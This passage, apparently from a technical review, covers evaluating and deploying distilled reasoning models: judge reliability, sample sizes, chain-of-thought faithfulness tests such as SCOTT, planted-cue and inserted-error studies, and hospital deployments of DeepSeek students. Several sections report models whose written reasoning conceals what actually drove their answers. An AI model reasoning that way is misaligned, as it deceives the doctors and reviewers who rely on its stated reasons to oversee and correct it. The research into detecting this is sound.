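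It also helps to report the share of rationales that contain any false step, which can be large even when few steps are false. *CQA-Eval* (2025), which studies how to evaluate long clinical answers on a small budget, similarly counts a passage as incorrect if any sentence in it is incorrect.

#### Checking the judge

Published figures give only a rough idea of how reliable a judge will be. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used language models as judges. Simple agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96% in the 13 studies that reported it, and tended to be highest on narrow tasks with clear criteria. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

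Simple agreement can also flatter a judge. If 90% of steps are true, a judge that calls everything true will agree with an expert 90% of the time and catch nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The lazy judge gets a kappa of 0, and a perfect judge gets 1. In the ten studies that reported kappa, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.88. The study with the lowest kappa had 80% simple agreement. Another judge scored 0.78 on ordinary medical concepts but 0.24 on ones the researchers had subtly altered, which is worrying for an audit meant to catch subtle errors.

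A good kappa may also measure agreement on the wrong question. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.709 between GPT-5-mini and a medical student on 355 reasoning steps, but they were rating how well each step matched a reference and contributed to the answer, not whether it was true. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating a judge against physicians separately for each criterion, because a judge that is good at spotting omissions may be poor at assessing safety.

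Experts need to label some of the same steps as the judge, without knowing the judge's labels or which model wrote each step. The subsample should include steps from both versions of the student, because a judge that treats them differently can create a false trend. It should also include steps that the judge passed, because any errors it missed will be among them. The PULSE reviewers broke each step into single claims and looked them up in medical references. They checked every rationale with a wrong answer, plus those for a random 100 questions with right answers (about 400 steps). Having two experts label at least some of the same steps shows how much they disagree, which limits what anyone can expect from the judge.

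#### Grading by severity

An error rate counts a misspelt drug name the same as a tenfold overdose. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) grades the severity of errors in 1,008 evaluations of models' clinical reasoning. Of the 93 errors, 27 were low, 56 medium and 10 high. None was critical, meaning that it could directly harm a patient.

Experts should write down what each severity grade means before they see any results. For a medical system, "low" might mean a wrong detail that would change nothing, and "high" a claim that could lead a doctor to the wrong treatment. The developer can then set a separate limit on errors for each grade, and may accept a student whose errors become more frequent but milder while rejecting one with fewer, more dangerous errors.

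#### How many steps to judge

For independent steps, the number needed to estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

For a rate of about 30%, a margin of 5 points requires a sample of about 323 steps (3.84 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.0025). *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) uses the same formula to calculate the margin from the sample size. With 3,864 items and 95.4% agreement between judge and annotators, its margin is 0.66 points.

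Steps from one rationale aren't independent, because a student that misunderstands a disease will probably say several false things about it. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike such steps are, from 0 for no more alike than any others to 1 for identical. With *k* steps per rationale, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (k − 1) × ρ

With seven steps per rationale and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.6. The audit then needs about 517 steps, or 74 rationales. At three minutes a step, an expert would need about 26 hours.

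The true correlation may be higher. If every step in the medical audit were independent, its main difference would be about 28 standard errors from zero. Jiang and colleagues allowed for clustering and reported 18, which suggests that clustering increases the variance by a factor of roughly 2.3. With that much clustering, the developer would need a little over 100 rationales.

Detecting a change takes a larger sample than measuring a single rate. With the factor of 1.6, an audit needs about 81 rationales from each version of the student to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40%, and about 314 from each to detect a rise from 30% to 35%. Using the same questions for both versions usually reduces these numbers somewhat. The estimates also depend on accurate labels, and a larger sample does not correct for a biased judge.

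Serious errors need a different calculation because they should be rare and reviewers hope to find none. If a fraction *p* of rationales contain a serious error, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent rationales is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. Finding none in 300 therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 1%, and a system that answers 10,000 questions a month could still produce about 100 rationales with serious errors in that time. If the reviewers find one, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. To support a limit of 0.1%, they would have to read about 3,000 rationales and find no serious errors.

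## Testing whether the written reasoning decides the answer

An audit like the one Jiang and colleagues ran can show how much of a student's reasoning is true, but not whether the student used that reasoning to reach its answer.

A rationale can be true but irrelevant. *SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a teacher model explains why someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries. The teacher wrote that the back is a part of the body and "is not a fruit", and concluded that the person would not enjoy it. Both statements are true and the conclusion is right, but the statements don't support it. The teacher took the conclusion from the prompt, which already contained the answer.

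A false rationale can also decide the answer. Suppose a student writes that strawberries grow at head height on trees, and answers that the person would enjoy picking them. When that sentence is changed to say that strawberries grow close to the ground, the student's answer switches to no. The false sentence decided the original answer, so a reader who spotted it would have found the cause of the mistake.

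*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of unfaithful rationale. In post-hoc reasoning, the model builds its steps to justify an answer it has already chosen. In a spurious chain, the steps look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer. The remark about fruit arguably fits both descriptions. Most cases are less obvious, so researchers alter the rationale and check whether the answer changes.

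### Cutting, altering and corrupting the rationale

The simplest test is truncation, which the medical audit used to check whether its student model was justifying an answer it had already reached. The tester cuts the rationale short at successive points and counts how often the answer at each cut matches the final one. If the answers nearly always match after one sentence, the rest of the rationale rarely changed the answer.

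*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), which describes the procedure, warns against overinterpreting its results. A model may settle on an answer early and still describe its reasons accurately, or it may keep changing its answer and leave out what caused the changes. According to *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), answers stay the same with and without reasoning mostly when the model already held a strong belief. A test set full of easy questions can therefore make any student look as if it ignores its own reasoning.

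The tester can also alter the reasoning by replacing words, deleting a step, or substituting an argument for a different answer. If the student's answer changes, the text has some influence on it. But scrambled text can change the answer simply because it is scrambled, so a plausible argument for another answer makes a better test than random words.

Repetition is the main difficulty in tests that delete steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measures how often removing a step changes the answer (necessity) and how often a single step is enough to recover it (sufficiency). Low necessity may mean that the written reasoning doesn't affect the answer, or that the student made the same point twice.

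The tester can also insert a false step into the student's own reasoning, discard everything after it, and let the student continue. If the student adopts the error and gets the answer wrong, the text influenced it. If it points out the error and corrects it, it was evidently processing the text. If it reaches the right answer without mentioning the error, it may have corrected the step or ignored it. A score based only on final answers can't separate the last two cases. It also makes correcting the error look like a bad result on the previous test, where an answer that never changes suggests that the reasoning has no effect on it.

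A failed repair is also ambiguous, because a model can recognise a mistake when asked about it and still follow it when writing. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested a teacher on 85 incorrect student attempts at problems the teacher could usually solve from scratch. When the teacher continued the student's reasoning, it often adopted the wrong conclusion. Yet when the experimenters asked it to list the errors in the same text, 73% to 81% of the errors it flagged were valid, even where it almost never recovered. The test did not measure how many errors the teacher missed, and another language model, Qwen3-8B, judged whether its flags were valid.

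### Predicting the answer from the rationale

Simulatability measures how much a rationale helps a second model to predict what the student answered:

simulatability = Acc(q, r → a′) − Acc(q → a′)

Here *q* is the question, *r* is the student's rationale and a′ is the student's answer, whether right or wrong. The second model predicts a′ once from the question and rationale together and once from the question alone. Acc is the share of its predictions that match a′. If it predicts 85% of the answers with the rationales and 60% without them, the score is 25 points.

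This test needs only the student's text, so it works on models whose internals are private. A low score can mean that the rationales don't fit their answers. But if the second model can already predict nearly every answer from the question alone, there is little room for a high score.

A high score is weak evidence of faithfulness. If the rationale contains "so the answer is no", the second model can read the answer off. Wang and colleagues call their measure LAS, after leakage-adjusted simulatability, but the formula they give is the plain difference, without the adjustment. Even when the rationale doesn't state the answer, a student that picks (b) out of habit and then writes an excellent argument for it will score well, because the measure depends on agreement between the text and the answer, regardless of which came first.

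### SCOTT, the first systematic remedy

SCOTT was the first systematic attempt to distil a student whose answers depend on its rationales. Earlier work had mostly pursued lower costs or higher accuracy. In a pilot study, Wang and colleagues examined 100 rationales that GPT-3 had written for StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require unstated background knowledge. Of these rationales, 42% added no information beyond what was in the question, and 37% did not justify the answer.

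SCOTT is designed to address two problems with training a student on a teacher's rationales. When the rationales have little to do with the answers, the student learns that the two needn't be connected. Even when the rationales are good, the student can often guess the answer from patterns in the question, without relying on the rationale it has just written. SCOTT addresses the first problem by changing how the teacher writes rationales, and the second by changing how the student is trained.

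#### Contrastive decoding

The teacher receives the gold answer *a* and writes a rationale for it. Ordinarily it would pick the most probable token at each position. Under contrastive decoding, a second run of the same teacher computes the probabilities again with the gold answer replaced by *w*, which is either a wrong answer or nothing at all. The gain for a token *t* is

G(t) = log P(t | q, a, text so far) − log P(t | q, w, text so far)

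and the teacher picks the token with the highest value of

log P(t | q, a, text so far) + G(t)

Suppose the teacher gives the word "body" a probability of 0.20 with either answer, so the word's gain is 0 and its total is −1.61. The word "bending" has a probability of 0.10 with the gold answer and 0.02 with the wrong one, so its gain is 1.61 and its total is −0.69. The teacher writes "bending", although "body" is twice as probable with the gold answer. The method therefore favours words that depend on the answer over words that are equally probable with either one.

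On the strawberry question, the teacher's rationale no longer mentioned fruit. With a wrong answer as the contrast, the rationale was that the spine supports the body and that a person with back pain would not be able to pick strawberries. This overstates the effect of back pain, but it does give a reason for the answer.

Three annotators judged 100 StrategyQA rationales from each way of writing them:

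| Teacher's method | Grammatical | Adds information | Supports the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Contrast with no answer | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Contrast with a wrong answer | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

The gains are substantial, but even with the best method, more than a third of the rationales did not support their answers. Agreement between the annotators was only fair (a kappa of 0.26).

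The method also does not check facts or logic. One of the teacher's rationales that annotators preferred was that a dozen pickles would be bad for high blood pressure because the recommended daily intake of sodium is 2,400 milligrams and the pickles contain about half a gram. Half a gram is roughly a fifth of that amount, so these figures don't support the conclusion.

#### Counterfactual training

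For the second problem, the teacher also writes a rationale r_w that argues for a wrong answer *w*. The student receives the question and this rationale, and learns to give the wrong answer. The total loss is

loss = −log P(r, a | q) − log P(w | q, r_w)

The first term is ordinary distillation on the rationale *r* and the gold answer *a*. The second covers only the tokens of the wrong answer, so it trains the student to follow the misleading rationale but not to write it.

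The same question now appears with two different answers, so the student has to use the rationale to tell which one to give.

However, a student might pass this test without using the rationale. Wang and colleagues marked each example with the keyword [Factual] or [Counterfactual] to avoid confusing the student. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so a student could learn to reverse its usual answer whenever it sees [Counterfactual]. On a five-option question, the keyword rules out only one option, so this shortcut is much less useful.

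#### What the students gained

The teacher in the main experiments was GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, and the students were 3-billion-parameter versions of T5. Wang and colleagues trained and tested the students on four sets of questions about everyday or scientific knowledge and averaged the results over five runs.

Students of the contrastive teachers generally had higher simulatability than students trained on ordinary machine-written rationales or human-written ones, and counterfactual training raised it further. Accuracy was comparable across the distilled students. The students trained on human rationales were slightly more accurate, but apparently not because they used the rationales. When Wang and colleagues randomly replaced half the tokens in those rationales, accuracy on one dataset fell by as little as 1.1%. The SCOTT students were more sensitive to this change,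 and counterfactual training made them more sensitive still.

They also tried the opposite, replacing each student's rationale with one the teacher had written for the gold answer. The SCOTT students improved more than the others. This shows that their answers respond to the text, which is necessary for a person to correct a model by editing its reasoning. But those replacements argued for the right answer throughout, and fixing one false sentence in the middle of a rationale might have a much smaller effect.

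Larger students were more accurate and less faithful. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better at answering from the question alone, which makes the rationale easier to ignore. SCOTT improved faithfulness at every size they tried, but a developer who switches to a larger student should repeat these tests.

SCOTT trains a student to follow a rationale even when it is wrong and leads to a wrong answer, whereas the CoPeD method of Xie and colleagues trains the student to reject a wrong rationale and write a better one. If a student's reasoning contains as many false steps as the medical audit suggests, making its answers depend more on that reasoning could lower its accuracy. SCOTT makes the most sense when the rationales are mostly true, or when someone will read and correct them.

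Contrastive decoding also needs an extra run of the teacher and its probability for every token, which rules out many commercial models.

#### Why showing the gold answer did not ruin SCOTT

SCOTT relies on showing the teacher the correct answer, a practice that lowered scores on competition mathematics by 16.2 points in Lee and colleagues' experiments. The difference between the tasks probably matters. SCOTT's questions require a fact or two and a short inference, so stating the conclusion early removes little from the rationale, whereas in a long calculation it removes the derivation the student was supposed to learn. Lee and colleagues likewise found that showing the answer did not clearly lower scores on multiple-choice tests.

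The aims also differ. SCOTT is designed to make the rationale support the answer, which is easier when the teacher is shown the answer, whereas Lee and colleagues measured whether students could solve new problems. SCOTT's experiments don't include a student trained on answer-blind rationales, so they can't rule out that showing the teacher the answer reduced accuracy. For mathematics, contrastive decoding might make the problem worse, because it favors the words that become more likely when the teacher is shown the answer. Counterfactual training doesn't have this drawback for the main rationales, and a developer could combine it with answer-blind ones.

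### Faithfulness in distilled reasoning models

SCOTT's students wrote a few sentences. The students of DeepSeek-R1 write pages, and their answers seem to depend more on what they write.

#### How often reasoning changes the answer

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared three models distilled from R1 with three ordinary instruction-tuned models and two models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. Each model answered multiple-choice questions before reasoning and again afterwards, on subjects including common sense, law-school logic and graduate science. The distilled models changed their answers in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the reinforcement-trained models. Many of the distilled models' changes corrected a wrong first answer.

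Part of this difference may come from poor first answers. A model that first guessed at random on a four-option question and then reasoned to an answer would change its answer 75% of the time. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the distilled students did start out much less certain. Their reasoning did influence their answers, but perhaps because the students had become bad at answering without it. In the medical audit, the distilled student also settled on an answer later than it had before training, though the shift was smaller.

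#### Influence without disclosure

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also planted misleading cues. In some prompts they added that a Stanford professor thought the answer was X, a randomly chosen option. In others they placed X in a block of data that looked like information about the question. When a model switched to X, they checked whether its written reasoning attributed the switch to the cue.

If a cue has already decided the answer, the probability of X should be high before the reasoning begins and stay high. In the two smaller distilled students, it often rose during the reasoning instead, even when the reasoning never acknowledged the cue. The text was leading the student to X without giving the real reason. In the reinforcement-trained models, the probability could be high from the start even when the reasoning gave the cue as a reason for the answer.

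A rationale can therefore influence the answer without disclosing what drove it, or disclose the cause without having much influence. Cutting a student model's reasoning short and checking whether its answers change tests only for influence. Testing for disclosure requires planted cues, which can reveal only the biases that the tester thought to plant.

#### Inserting an opposing argument

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested 12 open reasoning models, four of them trained on R1's reasoning. For each of 7,186 problems in seven fields, they had OpenAI's o3 write a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. They placed this argument at the start of the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They counted only cases where the argument opposed the model's earlier conclusion.

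A model had to meet two conditions to count as faithful. First, both with and without the inserted argument, its reasoning, explanation and answer had to support the same conclusion, or the model had to state a specific reason for changing its conclusion. Second, inserting the argument had to change the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer.

By this standard, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful. Most failures were inconsistencies, such as reasoning that supported one option followed by an answer that gave another. They were most common in mathematics and code, and less common in law and paper reviewing. After Han and colleagues accounted for the model and the task, accuracy was only weakly related to faithfulness, and the link could have been due to chance.

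The figure shouldn't be read as the share of answers with fabricated reasons. Taken literally, the second condition is also failed by a model that spots the flaw, explains it and returns to its original answer, which is what most people would want it to do. The figure also depends on another language model, again o3, to judge which conclusion each piece of text supported, though its judgments agreed well with those of human annotators.

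#### The disputed effect of reinforcement learning

Han and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning, the kind of training used in ordinary distillation, tended to preserve faithfulness, whereas adding reinforcement learning could reduce it. The step-deletion results in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* seem to conflict with this. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained with reinforcement learning, removing a step changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, but only 24% of the time on MedQA, the audit's set of medical questions. In general-purpose models, removing a step changed the answer less than 18% of the time.

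These studies measure different things. A model's answer can depend on every step it writes, even when those steps don't disclose that the model changed its answer. Han and colleagues also compared models within the same family, which is better evidence about the effect of training than a comparison between companies' products. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) argues that task difficulty also affects whether reasoning has a causal role at all. A developer shouldn't assume that either kind of training guarantees faithful reasoning, and should test the student on its own task.

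#### Recovering from inserted errors

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?*, disrupted models' correct reasoning at five points, from a tenth of the way through to nine-tenths. The seven disruptions included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact and a paragraph from Wikipedia. The models, several of them R1's students, then continued eight times from each disruption, and passed if most of the continuations reached the right answer.

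Nearly all the models usually recovered. After an invented rule about multiplying by nine, for instance, a 14-billion-parameter student wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem. R1's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, was the weakest. In a separate comparison, it passed about 65% of the time when continuing its own disrupted reasoning and 67% when continuing that of QwQ-32B, a much stronger model. QwQ-32B passed 97% of the time even when continuing the small student's reasoning, so the continuing model's ability mattered far more than which model had written the earlier text.

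These rates probably overstate how often students recover from errors, because von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had solved, and a student is more likely to detect an error on a problem that is easy for it. Confidently worded errors may be harder to recover from. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, they carried through to the answer in 36.8% of cases. Recovery also depends on the teacher. In Li and Goyal's test, models distilled from R1 generally recovered less often than those distilled from QwQ or Qwen3.

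Finding an error on request is a separate skill, and here distillation may leave a gap. Von Recum and colleagues asked models to locate the first mistake in a faulty chain of reasoning. These are the scores for two models of the same size:

| Task | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Matching brackets | 42.4% | 66.7% |
| Logical deduction | 31.4% | 66.9% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 89.4% | 90.3% |
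| Tracking swapped objects | 86.3% | 94.6% |
| Sorting words | 30.7% | 53.2% |

QwQ learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning, while the other model was trained to imitate R1's rationales. Their training differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation. It does suggest that a student model shouldn't be the only check on its own reasoning.

Having another model paraphrase the reasoning so far lowered accuracy more consistently than any other disruption, even though it introduced no error. The share of sentences expressing doubt fell from about 15% to 7%, and the students continued in the same assured tone, wrote less and got more answers wrong. Adding "Wait" after a disruption raised recovery, usually by a few points. Some of the hesitant phrasing that makes these texts tedious to read therefore seems to help the model, and a developer who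 tidies rationales before training could remove it.

#### Similar patterns of reasoning

A student can reproduce the structure of its teacher's reasoning without passing any of these tests. Matos, Silva and Gonçalo Oliveira (2025), in *Cognitive Flow*, compared R1 with its students of 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters on 748 mathematics problems at three levels of difficulty. They had a language model label each step by its function, such as breaking down the problem, calculating or concluding. They calculated how often one kind of step led to another, and compared the models' tables of these frequencies.

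The students resembled R1 under some conditions but diverged from it on simpler problems. Matos and colleagues take this as a sign that the students had not acquired R1's ability to adapt its approach to the problem. Compression may explain some of the difference, because they ran compressed versions of two of the students. Their method also measures resemblance to R1, not faithfulness. A student could switch from calculating to checking as often as R1 does and still get its answer from a pattern in the question.

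#### Unfaithfulness without any tampering

Tests that plant cues or edit reasoning create situations that may be rare in practice. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) avoided this by asking models pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X, and looking for models that gave the same answer to both.

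When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned correctly about hemispheres and answered no. When asked the reverse, it often answered no again, arguing that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of one another. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second. Either argument might seem acceptable on its own, but a model that applied one rule consistently would not use both.

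Across 4,834 pairs, the rate of such behaviour was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, the worst of the models tested, and 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, or about 18 pairs. A pair counted only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the mistakes matched the model's general lean towards yes or no on that kind of question. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a question may change which facts a model recalls, although they also found signs of the bias inside a model before it began to reason. Because the test uses only outputs, a model can pass even if its written reasoning misdescribes how it reached its answer.

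These were production models, and R1's low rate doesn't carry over to its students, because they copied its text and did not go through its training. But the test is easy to run on a student. It needs only pairs of questions that can't have the same answer, without access to the model's internals or any editing of its reasoning. For a student model used in medicine, a developer could ask whether drug A carries a greater risk of bleeding than drug B, and separately whether drug B carries a greater risk than drug A.

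### Whether faithfulness matters when the answer is right

Someone who needs only answers may reasonably not care whether a student model's written reasoning decides them, as long as the student is right, say, 95% of the time. That position is sound for some systems, because people can check the output itself. A program that passes its tests is useful however the model came to write it, and a valid proof is valid even if the model guessed the theorem first.

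The objection is weaker when people act on the reasons as well as the answer. Suppose an insurer's model recommends refusing a claim and writes that the roof was more than 20 years old. The owner produces an invoice showing that the roof is eight years old. Correcting the age should change the recommendation if the age decided it. But if the postcode did, the owner has disproved a reason that never mattered and still doesn't know the real one. Han and colleagues raise the same concern about explanations that conceal the influence of characteristics such as race or sex.

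The same problem affects anyone trying to correct the model. An engineer who finds a false step and fixes its source will see no improvement if the student wasn't using that step. SCOTT's editing experiments are useful here because they measured whether changing the rationale changed the answer. The problem also affects people who apply the model's reasons to new cases, such as a doctor who reads in a rationale that a symptom ruled out a disease and may apply that rule to the next patient. Above all, the doctor needs the rule to be true, and a faithful account of a false rule would not help. But even if the rule is true, the student's record of right answers is no evidence of how well the rule works if the student didn't use it.

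## Using a distilled system where decisions matter

Hospitals in China began installing DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models distilled from it within weeks of R1's release in January 2025. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed official WeChat posts up to 20 March 2025 from the country's 20 highest-ranked hospitals and ten others. Eight of the ten others ran at least one of the distilled models, with 32 or 70 billion parameters. Six of the top 20 reported one or two model sizes, and five of those six ran the full model, which has 671 billion parameters.

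The stated uses range from paperwork to treatment:

| Hospital | Student | Stated use |
|---|---|---|
| Union Hospital, Wuhan | 32B | Support for front-line diagnosis and treatment |
| Chongqing University Three Gorges Hospital | 70B | Disease analysis, reading reports, treatment recommendations |
| Rongxian Second People's Hospital | 70B | Decision support, treatment plans, quality control of records |
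| Yuxi People's Hospital | 32B | Describing features of images, office work |
| Third Affiliated Hospital of Jinzhou Medical University | 32B | Documents, contract review, quality control |

Much of the appeal of distilled models is their lower cost. Lv and colleagues estimate that the 32B student costs 100,000 to 300,000 yuan a year, the 70B student 400,000 to 1 million, and the full model at least 2 million. Privacy also matters, because many hospitals prefer to keep patient data on their own machines, as Chang, Xu and Wei (2025) explain in *The advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology bridges the gap*, a letter from neurosurgeons in Beijing. They add that hospitals have little real-world experience with such models.

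The hospitals may be running compressed versions of the 70B student. Lv and colleagues estimate that it needs 40 gigabytes of graphics memory, but at the usual 16 bits per parameter it would need about 140. A hospital that bought only the listed hardware would have to compress the model to about 4 bits per parameter, and DeepSeek's published scores might not hold for the compressed copy.

### What the hospitals disclosed

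For *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched the websites and WeChat accounts of China's top 100 hospitals up to June 2025. They found 58 DeepSeek deployments in 48 hospitals. Sixty per cent were meant to help with diagnosis, 50% with clinical documents and 40% with treatment or medication.

Only 21 of the 58 announcements clearly mentioned an assessment before launch. Thirteen gave a result, and none explained how the hospital had tested the model. Hospitals claimed 90% to 100% accuracy in diagnosis, whereas published studies that compared DeepSeek's diagnoses with known answers found 62% to 89%. The median test set in those studies had only 21 cases, and a model that gets 19 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 70% to 99%. None of the studies tested a model that a hospital had installed.

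Only five hospitals named any measures to manage the risks. One traced citations, and another made physicians ultimately accountable for decisions, though this doesn't give them time to look for mistakes.

Neither survey measured patient outcomes or whether the system improved or worsened doctors' decisions. In 32 of the 58 deployments, the hospital didn't disclose the version. The other 26 reported using R1, but hospitals use that name for both the full model and distilled models a twentieth of its size, so the figures don't show how many used a distilled model. Hospitals may also have run tests that they didn't publish, and an announcement on WeChat is partly publicity. Lv and colleagues describe a DeepSeek-based product from Digital Health China Technologies, a company listed among their affiliations.

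These surveys cover hospitals in the first half of 2025. They provide no evidence about banks, public bodies or employers, and the hospitals may have changed models since.

### Deciding whether the system suits the task

A developer or buyer should first estimate the harm a wrong answer would do, because that determines how much checking is justified. If a student model misfiles a contract, someone can move it the next day, but if it recommends ten times the right dose of a drug, the patient may die. The average error rate doesn't distinguish these cases, so the estimate has to cover the worst plausible errors as well as the typical ones.

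A wrong reason can cause harm even when the answer is right, so that harm needs a separate estimate. Suppose a student model recommends the right antibiotic but falsely writes that the patient has no history of kidney disease. The doctor prescribes the drug and pastes the text into the patient's record. A month later, another doctor reads the note and prescribes a drug that damages weak kidneys. This risk is high wherever the system drafts documents, as it did in half of the hospital deployments. It is much lower when the software discards the rationale and passes on only the answer.

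Reviewers also need enough time to check each case. Two reviewers who share 300 cases a day and work seven hours each have less than three minutes per case. They can't check a rationale of 6,100 tokens, the average for DeepSeek's mathematics examples, in that time, because it runs to about 4,600 words and takes about 19 minutes to read. They might be able to compare the recommendation with the patient's record and one passage from a guideline, so the developer should design the review around that comparison.

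Finally, the developer has to ask whether the system can decline a case and who would then take it. Passing a case on is useful only if that person has the time and information to decide it. The system shouldn't make or steer a decision, however well it scores, if a wrong answer could be disastrous, nobody can check the answer in time, and nobody can take over the doubtful cases.

### Why the teacher is a poor checker of its own student

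When the teacher checks the student's answers, it can't be expected to catch an error that it would make itself. Developers may choose it as the checker anyway, because it is usually more accurate than the student and they already have access to it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a student gets 500 of 10,000 cases wrong. If the teacher would give the same wrong answer in *S* of those cases and catches a share *c* of the rest, the number of errors left is

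S + (1 − c) × (500 − S)

| Checker | Errors it shares | Share of the rest it catches | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 500 |
| Independent | 0 | 80% | 100 |
| Teacher | 300 | 80% | 340 |
| Teacher, less overlap | 150 | 80% | 220 |
| Weak but independent | 0 | 40% | 300 |

If 300 of the 500 errors are shared, the teacher misses 340, more than three times as many as an equally skilled independent checker. Even if the teacher caught all of the other 200, 300 would remain. An independent checker that caught only a third of the 500 errors would do slightly better than the teacher.

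#### How much related models' errors overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. For 71 models answering four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on a second set of questions, most with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

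On the second set, models from the same maker agreed on their errors about 7 points more often, and models with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. More accurate models also agreed more often. On the four-option questions, agreement was about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only 2 points higher when they shared a maker. Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys, since accurate models will all "miss" a question whose recorded answer is wrong.

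Different brand names are weak evidence that two models are independent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

In the same study, models also acted as judges, with each judge's own answers treated as the correct ones. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same family, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever it matched their own. The same problem applies when a teacher model checks a weaker student's answers.

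Forecasting produces a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The contrast may be exaggerated, because part of the correlation comes from events that nobody could have predicted. Two forecasters who say 50% every time, for example, will always err in the same direction.

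These studies group models by maker, architecture or accuracy, so they don't isolate the pair that matters here, a teacher and a student trained on its rationales. The invented example's overlap of 300 errors is also pessimistic. If the teacher were wrong on half of the student's 500 errors and gave the same wrong answer on 60% of those, they would share 150 errors, and the teacher's check would leave 220. The medical audit is another reason not to assume the worst, because most of its student's additional false statements seemed to be new, and a teacher may well recognise a false claim that it would never have made.

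#### Measuring the overlap

A developer can measure the overlap on a few hundred cases with known answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* proposes a suitable procedure. Each model answers every question five times, which gives 25 pairs of answers per question for any two models. The 2026 paper then calculates

pairs in which both are wrong with the same answer ÷ pairs in which at least one is wrong

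If the invented teacher made 400 errors and shared 300 of the student's 500, dividing the shared errors by all the distinct errors made by either model would give 300 ÷ 600, or 50%. Dividing by the student's errors alone is more useful for choosing a checker, because the result, 60%, is the share of the student's errors that the checker would probably approve.

The best independent checks may be conventional programs rather than language models. For example, a program that compares a dose with the range in the hospital's formulary is unlikely to repeat the student model's pharmacology errors. It takes little compute to run, but someone has to write and maintain the rules, and it covers only the cases they thought to include.

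Reviewing false alarms usually costs more than running the checker. If an independent checker catches 400 errors but also flags 5% of the 9,500 correct cases, reviewers receive 875 cases, 475 of which are correct. At five minutes per case, the review takes about 73 hours.

### Passing uncertain cases to a person

A student model can decline to answer when its confidence falls below a threshold. One way to estimate confidence is to sample 20 answers to the same question and measure what share agree, though this takes 20 times as much computing as a single answer.

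The threshold should depend on what errors cost. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is right, *h* the cost of acting on a wrong answer and *r* the cost of having a person decide the case. Acting on the student's answer has an expected cost of (1 − p) × h, so it is worth passing the case on when

p < 1 − r ÷ h

If a human review costs €20 and a wrong answer costs €2,000, the student should send a case to a reviewer whenever it is less than 99% confident. If a wrong answer costs only €200, the threshold drops to 90%. Both thresholds assume that the reviewer is always right. If reviewers get 3% of these cases wrong, the threshold in the first example falls to 96%, because review no longer removes all the risk.

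Suppose the 2,000 least certain of the 10,000 cases contain 300 of the 500 errors. Passing them to staff leaves 200 errors among the other 8,000 cases, which cuts the error rate from 5% to 2.5%. At six minutes a case, it takes 200 hours of staff time. Hospitals and insurers often buy these systems to save that time, so there will be pressure to lower the threshold after launch. Before launch, the developer should set the threshold and decide who may change it.

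The formula works only if the student's confidence is well calibrated on the cases it will face. Distillation improved calibration in the medical audit, but only on exam questions, which are tidier than real patients' cases and offer four answers to choose from. The same training made the student's reasoning less truthful, so a threshold on confidence in the answer may catch wrong answers well but let through many false reasons.

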